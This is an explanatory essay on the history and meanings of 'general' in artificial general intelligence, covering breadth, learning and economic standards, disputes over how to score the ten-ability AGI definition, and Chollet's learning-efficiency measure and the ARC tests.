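# What "general" means in artificial general intelligence, and whether one system could bring together knowledge from every field

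## The term AGI and the two questions about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is not limited to one kind of task. A chess program can only play chess, but a person can learn chess, cook a meal and fill in a tax return. The term dates from 1997. A small group of researchers took it up after 2002, and large AI companies now build their strategy around it. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* defines AGI as a system with general ability, at human level or beyond, to learn, reason and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks. It also warns that people mean different things by "human-level" and that no test is universally accepted.

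The term AGI raises two questions. The first is what "general" requires: doing many kinds of task, learning new ones quickly, or doing most of the work that people are paid for. This is partly a dispute about words, and the history of the word "general" explains much of it. The second is whether a single central system could be aware of context in every domain and so use whatever facts are relevant to a case, whichever field they come from. The answer depends on what machines can do, however "general" is defined.

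### From programs for any problem to programs for one

The ambition is older than the term AGI. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for money to run a two-month, ten-person summer study at Dartmouth College. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* quotes their application, which the Oxford English Dictionary credits with the first use of the words "artificial intelligence". The four started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence once someone had described it precisely enough. They did not restrict the conjecture to any field.

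Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw took this literally. They wrote the Logic Theorist in 1956 and the General Problem Solver in 1957. UMBC ebiquity's *Allen Newell* lists both among the earliest AI programs. Newell and Simon (1958) kept the word "general" in the title of *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. The General Problem Solver used means–ends analysis, which compares the present state of a problem with the goal, picks out a difference between them, finds and applies an operation that reduces it, and repeats. Its makers could call the program general because nothing in this loop is specific to logic or geometry.

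According to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*, the program could solve, in principle, any problem that someone could write as formulas of a certain logical form, with a path from the starting assumptions to the conclusion. A person had to write the formulas, which is easy for a proof in geometry but is most of the work for a sick patient. In practice, the number of possible paths also grows so fast with the size of a problem that the search soon becomes impractical. Newell and Simon (1976) nevertheless kept the aim of generality, and their Turing Award lecture used the phrase "general intelligent action", which Wiktionary's *artificial general intelligence* still gives as a synonym for AGI.

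Nearly the opposite approach worked in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) presented "knowledge engineering", the craft of putting specialists' knowledge into a program, and pointed to systems that had reached expert level in scientific and medical inference. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defined an expert system as a program that uses substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solve problems. Relying on specialized knowledge made these programs capable but also limited them. A program full of rules about blood infections could do well on blood infections but could not help with mineral deposits. Chess programs, diagnostic tools and self-driving software were limited in the same way, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes them as intelligent only within their own domains.

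By the late 1990s, some researchers thought the field had strayed from its original goal of building broadly capable machines. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, came to symbolize this trend. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people adopted the term "AGI" to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games. She also notes that some of the supposedly frivolous work, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

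### Who coined the term, and when

The earliest known use of the term comes from outside AI research. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) wrote about arms races and worried about what would happen once a military production system could run without people. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to pick up knowledge of any kind and reason with it, and could do the thinking that people now do at almost every stage of industrial or military work. He added that they need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

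Nobody in AI seems to have noticed, and the term that spread came from an email exchange about five years later. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to broad, human-level AI. Their working title, "Real AI", was bound to annoy other researchers because it implied that their work was not real AI. According to *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011), Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he preferred it to "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, for two reasons. Calling one kind of AI strong implied that other kinds were weak, which seemed an insult to the builders of Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for what Goertzel summarises as the hypothesis that a system that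 behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

He also liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists still dispute what g is, so the meaning of the G in AGI was unsettled from the start.

Reference works disagree about the date, mostly because they are dating different events:

| Date | Event | Who gives this date for the term |
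|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud uses and defines it | Wiktionary, for the first use |
| About 2002 | Legg suggests it to Goertzel | Wiktionary, for its spread |
| 2006–07 | Goertzel and Pennachin's book appears | IBM, which says 2007 |

Dictionary.com's entry for *artificial general intelligence* dates the first record of the term to "2005–10", which Gubrud's paper shows to be at least eight years too late. Goertzel remembers his book as coming out in 2005, but the hardcover appeared at the end of November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007. His 2011 post also says he met Gubrud at the second AGI conference "in 2010". The conference has run every year since 2008, so the second was in 2009, the year he gives for the meeting in a later interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013). In the same interview, Goertzel calls Gubrud's use of the term a passing one. This understates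 it, since Gubrud uses the term in his abstract and defines it in the text. Gubrud used the term first, but today's usage descends from Legg's suggestion.

A community formed around the term. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist, ran a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had such ambitions but kept quiet about them because they feared for their reputations. He wanted the conferences open to every approach, and he deliberately separated the goal from any particular method. This helped attendance, and it probably also helped keep the definition loose, since a group that agrees only on a goal has little reason to define it exactly.

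Companies then adopted the term. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter, defining it in terms of economically valuable work. Ideas of what AGI should do also narrowed. In 1970 Minsky had predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI then shrank to mental tasks, and later to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might mark AGI's arrival, the term had "steered trillions of dollars in investment", Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

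### The basic vocabulary

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as translating a letter or finding the fault in a circuit. A domain is a field of knowledge or a family of similar tasks, such as medicine, chess or contract law. Researchers compare systems, or versions of the same system, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A good score is direct evidence only about the tasks in the benchmark. Mitchell applies this point to exams written for people, noting that a machine that gets a human's mark on the bar exam cannot necessarily do what a human with that mark could do.

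Most of the systems now in dispute are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, which store what the model has learned. The context window is the amount of text or other input the model can take into account at one time, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A fact in an answer can therefore come from the parameters or from something a person or another program has put in the context window.

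### Generality and level of ability

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from conflating the range of tasks a system can attempt with how well it does each one. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models wrote clumsily and got a lot wrong, but they could attempt a recipe, a poem or a summary of a contract. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws this contrast in his conversation with Musser. He concludes that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, and that everything since has been an improvement in how well they perform.

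Suppose a calculator and an early language model are tested on ten tasks, each marked out of 100. The calculator scores 100 on arithmetic and 0 on the other nine, while the language model scores 10 on all ten. Both average 10, so the average doesn't distinguish them. If the pass mark is 5, the language model passes all ten tasks and the calculator passes one. If the pass mark is 50, the language model passes none and the calculator still passes one. So although generality and level are separate ideas, nobody can measure generality without first choosing a level. Agüera y Arcas needs a low pass mark to reach his conclusion. Someone who requires human-level work on each task will find almost no generality in the same early models.

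Several people have tried to separate generality from degree of intelligence. Goertzel presented a formal definition of generality at the 2010 AGI conference. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that grades a system's performance and separately classes the system as narrow or general. In everyday talk, people still often confuse the two, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. Superintelligence requires both, as Bostrom (1997), a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

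### Three meanings of "general"

Current arguments about AGI rely mostly on three standards for "general". Under the breadth standard, a system is general if it performs well in many varied domains. Under the learning standard, a system is general if it quickly gets good at tasks nobody prepared it for. Under the economic standard, a system is general if it can do most paid work at least as well as the people paid to do it.

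Definitions of AGI often mix these standards. Gubrud combined breadth with economic competence by asking for general knowledge and the ability to stand in for people in industry and war. Stanford HAI's definition combines a wide range of tasks with the ability to learn. Mixing standards causes problems when a system meets one but not another. For example, a model with vast reading might answer questions in fifty fields and still be slow to learn an unfamiliar game. Hardly anyone defends the most literal reading of "general", on which a system could solve every possible problem. Goertzel rejects it outright because every real system has limits and solves some kinds of problem better than others.

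### The central-system claim in four premises

The claim that one system could be aware of context across all domains depends on four conditions, which an example helps to separate. Suppose a farmer asks whether to spray an orchard this afternoon. No single profession covers everything the right answer may depend on: the life cycle of a moth, the wind forecast, the rules on spraying near streams, the neighbour's beehives, and a clause in the supermarket's contract to buy the apples.

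1. It is one system. The farmer could get an answer from a weather service, a legal database and a language model working together behind one screen, and it is not obvious whether that makes one system or three. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for a single computer or a number of interconnected ones. Today's language models already call on other programs to cover their weak spots, so the premise needs some account of what makes many parts one.

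2. It can hold the knowledge. The moth, the stream rules and the contract have to be in the model's parameters or in some store that it can reach. An expert system held one field, by design. Here the demand is for all fields, kept up to date, and for facts that may not be in any document, like the neighbour's decision last week to move the hives.

3. It can find what is relevant. The farmer did not mention bees. A system might contain everything ever published about bees and still answer the question without them, because nothing in the wording pointed that way. This difficulty tends to grow with the store, since the more a system holds, the more it has to pass over.

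4. It can combine what it finds. Suppose that spraying at dusk would spare the bees, that the wind will drop only at noon, and that the contract rules out the one product that is safe for bees at midday. Five correct warnings in a row do not tell the farmer what to do. Someone or something has to work out how the facts from one field change the meaning of the facts from another.

The claim can fail at any of the four, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Passing every examination in every subject is some evidence that a system can hold knowledge, but very little evidence that it would notice the beehives.

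Knowing whether a system is AGI also doesn't settle whether it can bring together knowledge from different fields. A few hundred specialised programs with a dispatcher in front might do most paid work, and so count as AGI by the economic standard, without ever combining knowledge about the contract with knowledge about the beehives. Conversely, a single system might use every relevant fact to answer the farmer's question and still be poor at learning a new skill. The central-system claim would then hold for a system that fails the learning standard.

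## General as breadth: how many kinds of task a system can do

A test of breadth needs a list of domains, a pass mark for each, and a rule for systems that pass some and fail others. These choices largely determine the result. The most detailed attempt so far, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), takes its list from the psychology of human intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth ten points each, and a system has to score 100 to count as AGI.

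### Ten abilities, ten points each

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of different tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on another, psychologists treat both tests as measures of a single ability. The theory sorts the results into three layers, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the middle layer, adapted the human tests for machines, and graded two OpenAI models in 2025:

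| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Give the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fit a three-city trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
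| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

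The definition consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed benchmark, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't handle images or sound in these tests. So about a third of the gain was breadth in the plainest sense, because GPT-5 could attempt kinds of task that GPT-4 couldn't. Most of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning.

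The profile is also uneven within each ability. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what another person knows. It got half marks for finding the rule behind a pattern, and none for adapting to a sorting rule that it had to infer from being told "right" or "wrong". In hearing, it got full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. Researchers call a profile jagged when it is far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. GPT-5 reads and writes much faster than any person, but it starts each session with no memory of earlier conversations.

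These results are for a 2025 model, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, so 57% is not a measure of AI today. Hendrycks and colleagues' official page for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and a paper from November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still relies on the 2025 scores. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expects ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thinks that long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough.

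### What to do about a zero

GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which add up to 57 out of 100. The lowest score is 0, which makes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the scores' product) 0 as well.

The three answers differ because they rest on different ideas of how abilities work together. Adding the scores assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, as good marks in history can offset bad marks in chemistry on a school report. Taking the lowest score assumes that a system is only as good as its worst part. This seems harsh for a mind, since a deaf mathematician would score zero on hearing but is still intelligent. The geometric mean falls between the two, but it is zero if any score is zero.

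Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing. He uses the generalised mean, which for scores s₁ to s₁₀ is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so its limit, the geometric mean, is used instead. At −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. He used the first version of the definition paper, which put GPT-5's total one point higher, at 58%, but this makes little difference.

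Fourati's treatment of zero scores matters slightly more. He replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works, and this is the only reason his table shows a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. With a true zero, the mean is zero at p = 0 and below, and the average over the whole range of p drops to about 22%.

GPT-5 scores 24% on Fourati's coherence measure and 57% on the ordinary average. Fourati points out that 24% is closer to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the lower number, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two different tests to agree, and harder puzzles would have favoured an even lower one. His simulation of an improved model is more useful. If the score for long-term memory storage rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed,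 the ordinary average would rise by only three points, while the coherence measure would rise substantially. Someone who thinks that memory is holding the whole system back will therefore prefer the coherence measure.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects instead that the definition treats intelligence as a flat checklist. Equal weights imply that being slow is as serious a defect as having no memory. Reynolds thinks having no memory is worse, because a slow system can still build on its experience. He also objects to testing a system only once. Suppose a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, in a fresh session. He would say the 70% measured something temporary. He sees general intelligence as a cluster of abilities together with whatever keeps them stable under stress, so he thinks evaluators should retest a system after a delay,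 or with outside aids switched off, and check whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses persists.

The demand for retesting seems right, and it would take evaluators little effort. The case for new weights is less convincing. Reynolds bases his illustrative weights on how strongly each ability correlates with g in humans and on which abilities others depend on. Reasoning gets 14%, speed gets 6%, and long-term memory storage gets 7%, which is less than before. With these weights, GPT-5 scores about 64%, higher than before, even though it has no lasting memory and Reynolds thinks lasting memory is essential. No weighted average can really fix this. If storage carries 7% of the weight, a system without any can still reach 93%, and limiting such a system to 50% would mean giving half the weight to storage alone.

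Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They say that their equal weights are one choice among many, that a system scoring 90% with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and that evaluators should report the whole profile along with the total. Their definition of AGI also requires full marks in every area, so a strength can't make up for a weakness. The dispute over averages is therefore about how close a system is to AGI, and a claim like "halfway to AGI" depends heavily on the formula used to calculate the total.

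### Who decides what counts as one domain

The boundaries between domains matter a great deal under a strict rule about weak spots. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists sixteen broad abilities from the human research, including smell, touch and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the physical ones because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors and limbs. A robotics researcher might reasonably say that this leaves out the hardest abilities.

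The list of sixteen also counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the definition of AGI counts them as two. If someone merged them again, GPT-5 would score 2 out of 10 on the combined ability, halfway between its separate scores of 0 and 4. With nine equally weighted abilities, its average would rise from 57% to 61% and its geometric mean from 0 to about 54%, even though the model had not changed.

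Splitting abilities has the opposite effect. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the parts of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability falls from 70% to 19% because it scored zero on adapting to a hidden rule, a part worth a single point. A badly drawn boundary between abilities shifts an ordinary average by a few points but can decide the result under the stricter measures, so anyone who wants to penalise weak spots needs a better argument for the list of abilities.

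One weakness can also show up under several headings. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a pattern-matching intelligence test when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures. They conclude that GPT-5's remaining trouble with reasoning probably comes from poor vision. Poor vision also lowers the model's scores in working memory, where four of the ten points are for visual tasks, and in speed, where several tests use images or sound. Counting each underlying fault once would give a different profile from scoring the ten headings separately.

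Still, there is a good argument for using the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychologists had settled its structure before anyone used it to judge AI, so nobody can make a favourite system seem general by dropping the abilities it lacks. But categories found by testing people may not fit machines. In humans, storing and retrieving memories are closely linked, whereas a language model can have vast stored knowledge and no way to add to it.

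Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten abilities, but divides them differently. Its co-authors include Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. The paper's ten abilities are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and self-restraint, problem solving, and social cognition. General knowledge falls under memory, and neither mathematics nor reading and writing has a heading of its own. Those three subjects supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. On DeepMind's list, a model would therefore gain less from broad knowledge and lose more if it couldn't tell when it was wrong.

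Burnell and colleagues also propose a different standard of comparison. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the share of those people the system beats on each ability. They don't propose a single total score. They consider a system to have a significant weakness if it scores below the median person on even one ability. So far they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems, because good tests are still scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Their list differs most from the other list on these same abilities, so nobody knows yet how much the choice of list would change the assessment of a real model.

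### Grading breadth without a fixed list

Some researchers have tried to rate how general a system is without first agreeing on ten headings. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, places systems on a grid of performance, measured by the percentage of people the system beats, and breadth. The chess program Stockfish is at the top of the narrow column, and an early language model is near the bottom of the general one. Burnell and colleagues, who build on the grid, stress that a system has to do well on both performance and breadth. Unlike a single total, the grid doesn't let a high score in arithmetic make up for a lack of breadth. But it doesn't specify how many kinds of task a system must handle to count as general, and a split into two categories is coarse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use five degrees of generality instead, which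 makes the division finer, but someone still has to decide where each degree begins.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, measures generality by how evenly a system performs across tasks of equal difficulty. Imagine two systems that each solve 50 out of 100 tasks. One solves the easier half of the tasks in every field, while the other solves every task in half the fields and none in the rest. The first is more general by this measure because its results at each level of difficulty are the same in every field. Since a system of modest ability can be very general and a highly capable one barely general, this approach separates generality from ability better than a pass mark does.

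The weak point is the word "difficulty", because somebody has to rank the tasks, and different tasks are hard for people and for machines. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for reasoning about shapes, such as deciding which flat pattern folds into a cube. These results look very uneven when tasks are ranked by their difficulty for people, but they would look smoother under a ranking based on difficulty for language models, because the cube task would then count as hard.

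Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlation between test scores that underlies the g factor, rather than the number of things a person can do, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He analysed the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks as if they were people's scores on intelligence tests. On five of the benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among the 19 models with complete results, so a model that did well on one of these benchmarks nearly always did well on the others. In humans, the figure is usually 40% to 60%.

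The pattern may be weakening in later models. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length before answering. Krakauer reads this as the start of specialisation, but the later group contains just four models, and he says he can't confirm the change statistically. Much of the high figure for the whole period also comes from models getting better at everything over time.

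Even a solid result of this kind would be weak evidence of breadth. A common factor describes how systems in a group differ from one another. If every model scores zero on long-term memory, the scores don't vary, so memory can't affect the factor. The whole group could therefore share a large gap in ability and still look "general" in the psychologists' sense.

### Jaggedness in late 2026

By November 2026 the gaps had become harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 and wrote about it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. His working definition of AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which excludes physical work and most human interaction. He concluded that Fable "almost" met this definition and called it "Jagged AGI".

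Mollick gave Fable tasks from unrelated fields. It read the code of the apps that control a small USB keyboard and, on its first try, turned the keyboard into a games console with six working games. When he asked it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and designed a service to tell equipment salespeople about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, which Fable estimated had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

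The other trials showed more gaps. Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on each of 35 major works. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was a joyless set of web pages with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but caught none of them on its own. It also wrote an economics paper estimating that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. The question and the research design were good, but the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also failed to register its plan in advance, although Mollick had asked it to.

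These are one enthusiast's informal trials, with no scoring and no human experts doing the same tasks, and Mollick says that no person has fully checked the economics paper. The trials can't show how often Fable fails, but they do suggest that its weaknesses have changed. An evaluator who listed coding, business, literature and economics as four domains would probably give Fable good marks in all of them and call it broad. Yet similar faults appeared in literature and economics, where Fable failed to detect that its work was dull or had gone on too long. DeepMind's list covers such faults under metacognition and executive functions, but the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues have no obvious place for them, so a model could greatly improve its score and still have them.

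### A switchboard with a thousand programs

Suppose an engineer builds a switchboard that passes each question to one of a thousand narrow programs. Each program is superb at one kind of task, such as playing chess, translating Portuguese or reading X-rays, and useless at any other. By a simple count of the kinds of task it can do, the switchboard is far broader than any human being.

Many people feel that this is a trick, but it is hard to say why without giving up on breadth as the test. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. They want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules, and they note that the human brain has specialised parts too. By their standard, the switchboard's construction doesn't count against it. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, the software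 around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such help. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that create an illusion of generality, such as a language model using a search tool because it can't reliably recall facts, or keeping weeks of notes in its context window because it can't form lasting memories. So the same model with a search engine and a notes file may get credit for memory from one group and not from the other. The two groups disagree about what counts as part of the system, and counting domains won't resolve that.

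The count is also easy to inflate. If the engineer's thousand programs each play a different board game, a generous examiner could count a thousand domains where a strict one would count only games. Fixing the list of domains in advance solves this. A more serious difficulty is that many tasks need several skills at once. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that following a film takes hearing, sight and working memory together. The switchboard could send the film to its speech program or its image program, but neither would understand the plot. The engineer could add a program for each pair of skills, but a thousand skills make 499,500 pairs, and some tasks need three. Or the engineer could improve the dispatcher until it can break a question into parts, send them out and make sense of the answers, but then the dispatcher would be doing most of the thinking and would no longer be just a switchboard.

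How much this lowers the switchboard's score depends on the exam. If every question calls for a single skill, the switchboard could outscore any person. The more the questions mix skills, the worse it does, even if the exam covers the same subjects. A breadth score therefore depends on how the examiner writes the questions as well as on how many subjects they cover.

New problems are even harder for the switchboard. If someone invents a game after the engineer has finished the thousandth program, the dispatcher has no program for it. A person who knew only a few of the switchboard's thousand skills could be playing the new game within an hour, though badly. The ten-ability definition does include some unfamiliar problems, mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, but that ability is worth only ten points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the breadth in this definition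 as coverage across domains, not the ability to handle unfamiliar conditions.

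## General as learning: how quickly a system picks up something new

Under the learning standard, the main failing of the switchboard with a thousand programs is that it can't play a newly invented game. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gave this standard its most exact form. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that the field had spent decades measuring skill, and that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more built-in knowledge or training data.

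One way to make a program skilled at a task is to write the solution into it, as the makers of Deep Blue did for chess. Another is to supply so much training data that the program hardly ever meets an unfamiliar situation. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its move. With enough entries, it could play almost any video game well, but the entries for one game would not help it with the next.

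He thought the game-playing systems of the time had much the same weakness. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

### What the definition measures

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how much the tasks differ from that experience. An AI is general, in his sense, if it can learn the range of things people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

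Chollet calls the range of tasks the scope. Someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and he chooses tasks that matter to people. Skill is the average score on new cases of a task, and a fair comparison uses the same pass mark for every learner.

The other terms are amounts of information. Chollet measures them by algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Suppose the shortest program that does some task well enough is 1,000 characters long. A system's priors are the share of those 1,000 characters that it effectively contains before training starts. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing Roman history adds almost nothing to a system's priors when the task is chess. Experience is the relevant information that the system meets in training and hasn't yet absorbed. A repeated example adds to experience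 only if the system didn't fully absorb it before, so a slow learner that has to see the same thing ten times is counted as having more experience than a fast learner that sees the same examples.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the 1,000 characters still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that gets every training example right. In a small example from Chollet, the training data label −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it gets the next number wrong, because −0.1 is true. A longer program that remembers both training numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule had kept working, the difficulty would have been zero, and the system would have received no credit for learning the task.

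Each task then contributes roughly this much to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through, so a learner that reaches the pass mark only half the time gets about half the credit.

### Ten examples or a million

Suppose two learners have to sort a warehouse's returned goods into items to resell and items to scrap. Both end up sorting 90% of new items correctly, but one needed 10 examples and the other needed 1,000,000. The values below are invented to fit Chollet's rules, with priors and experience given as multiples of the information in the solution:

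| | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 20 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| **Result** | **0.6** | **0.0004** |

The slow learner scores lower for two reasons. It takes in twenty times as much information as the solution contains, because it misses most of what each item could teach it. Its million items also cover nearly every kind of return, so the simplest program that fits them is already close to the full solution, and the learner gets little credit for generalising. On these numbers, the quick learner is about 1,300 times as efficient, whereas counting examples alone would make it 100,000 times as efficient. A machine with the sorting rules built in would need no examples and would score zero, because it had nothing to learn.

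A warehouse manager who only wants the goods sorted has no reason to care how efficiently the system learns, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. Efficiency matters once the warehouse starts selling something else, which is also why the definition averages over many tasks.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet offers it as a guide to designing tests and says it is not the one true definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. The doubt seems fair, because a slow learner who eventually does something remarkable would score very low on the formula.

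### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), approximates the definition by limiting experience and priors. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Experience is limited because each puzzle has few examples and a different rule, and some puzzles stay private so that developers can't prepare for them. To limit priors, the puzzles avoid language and school knowledge and rely on what some psychologists think people know from birth, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared.

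The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scores rose quickly once companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports.

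ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

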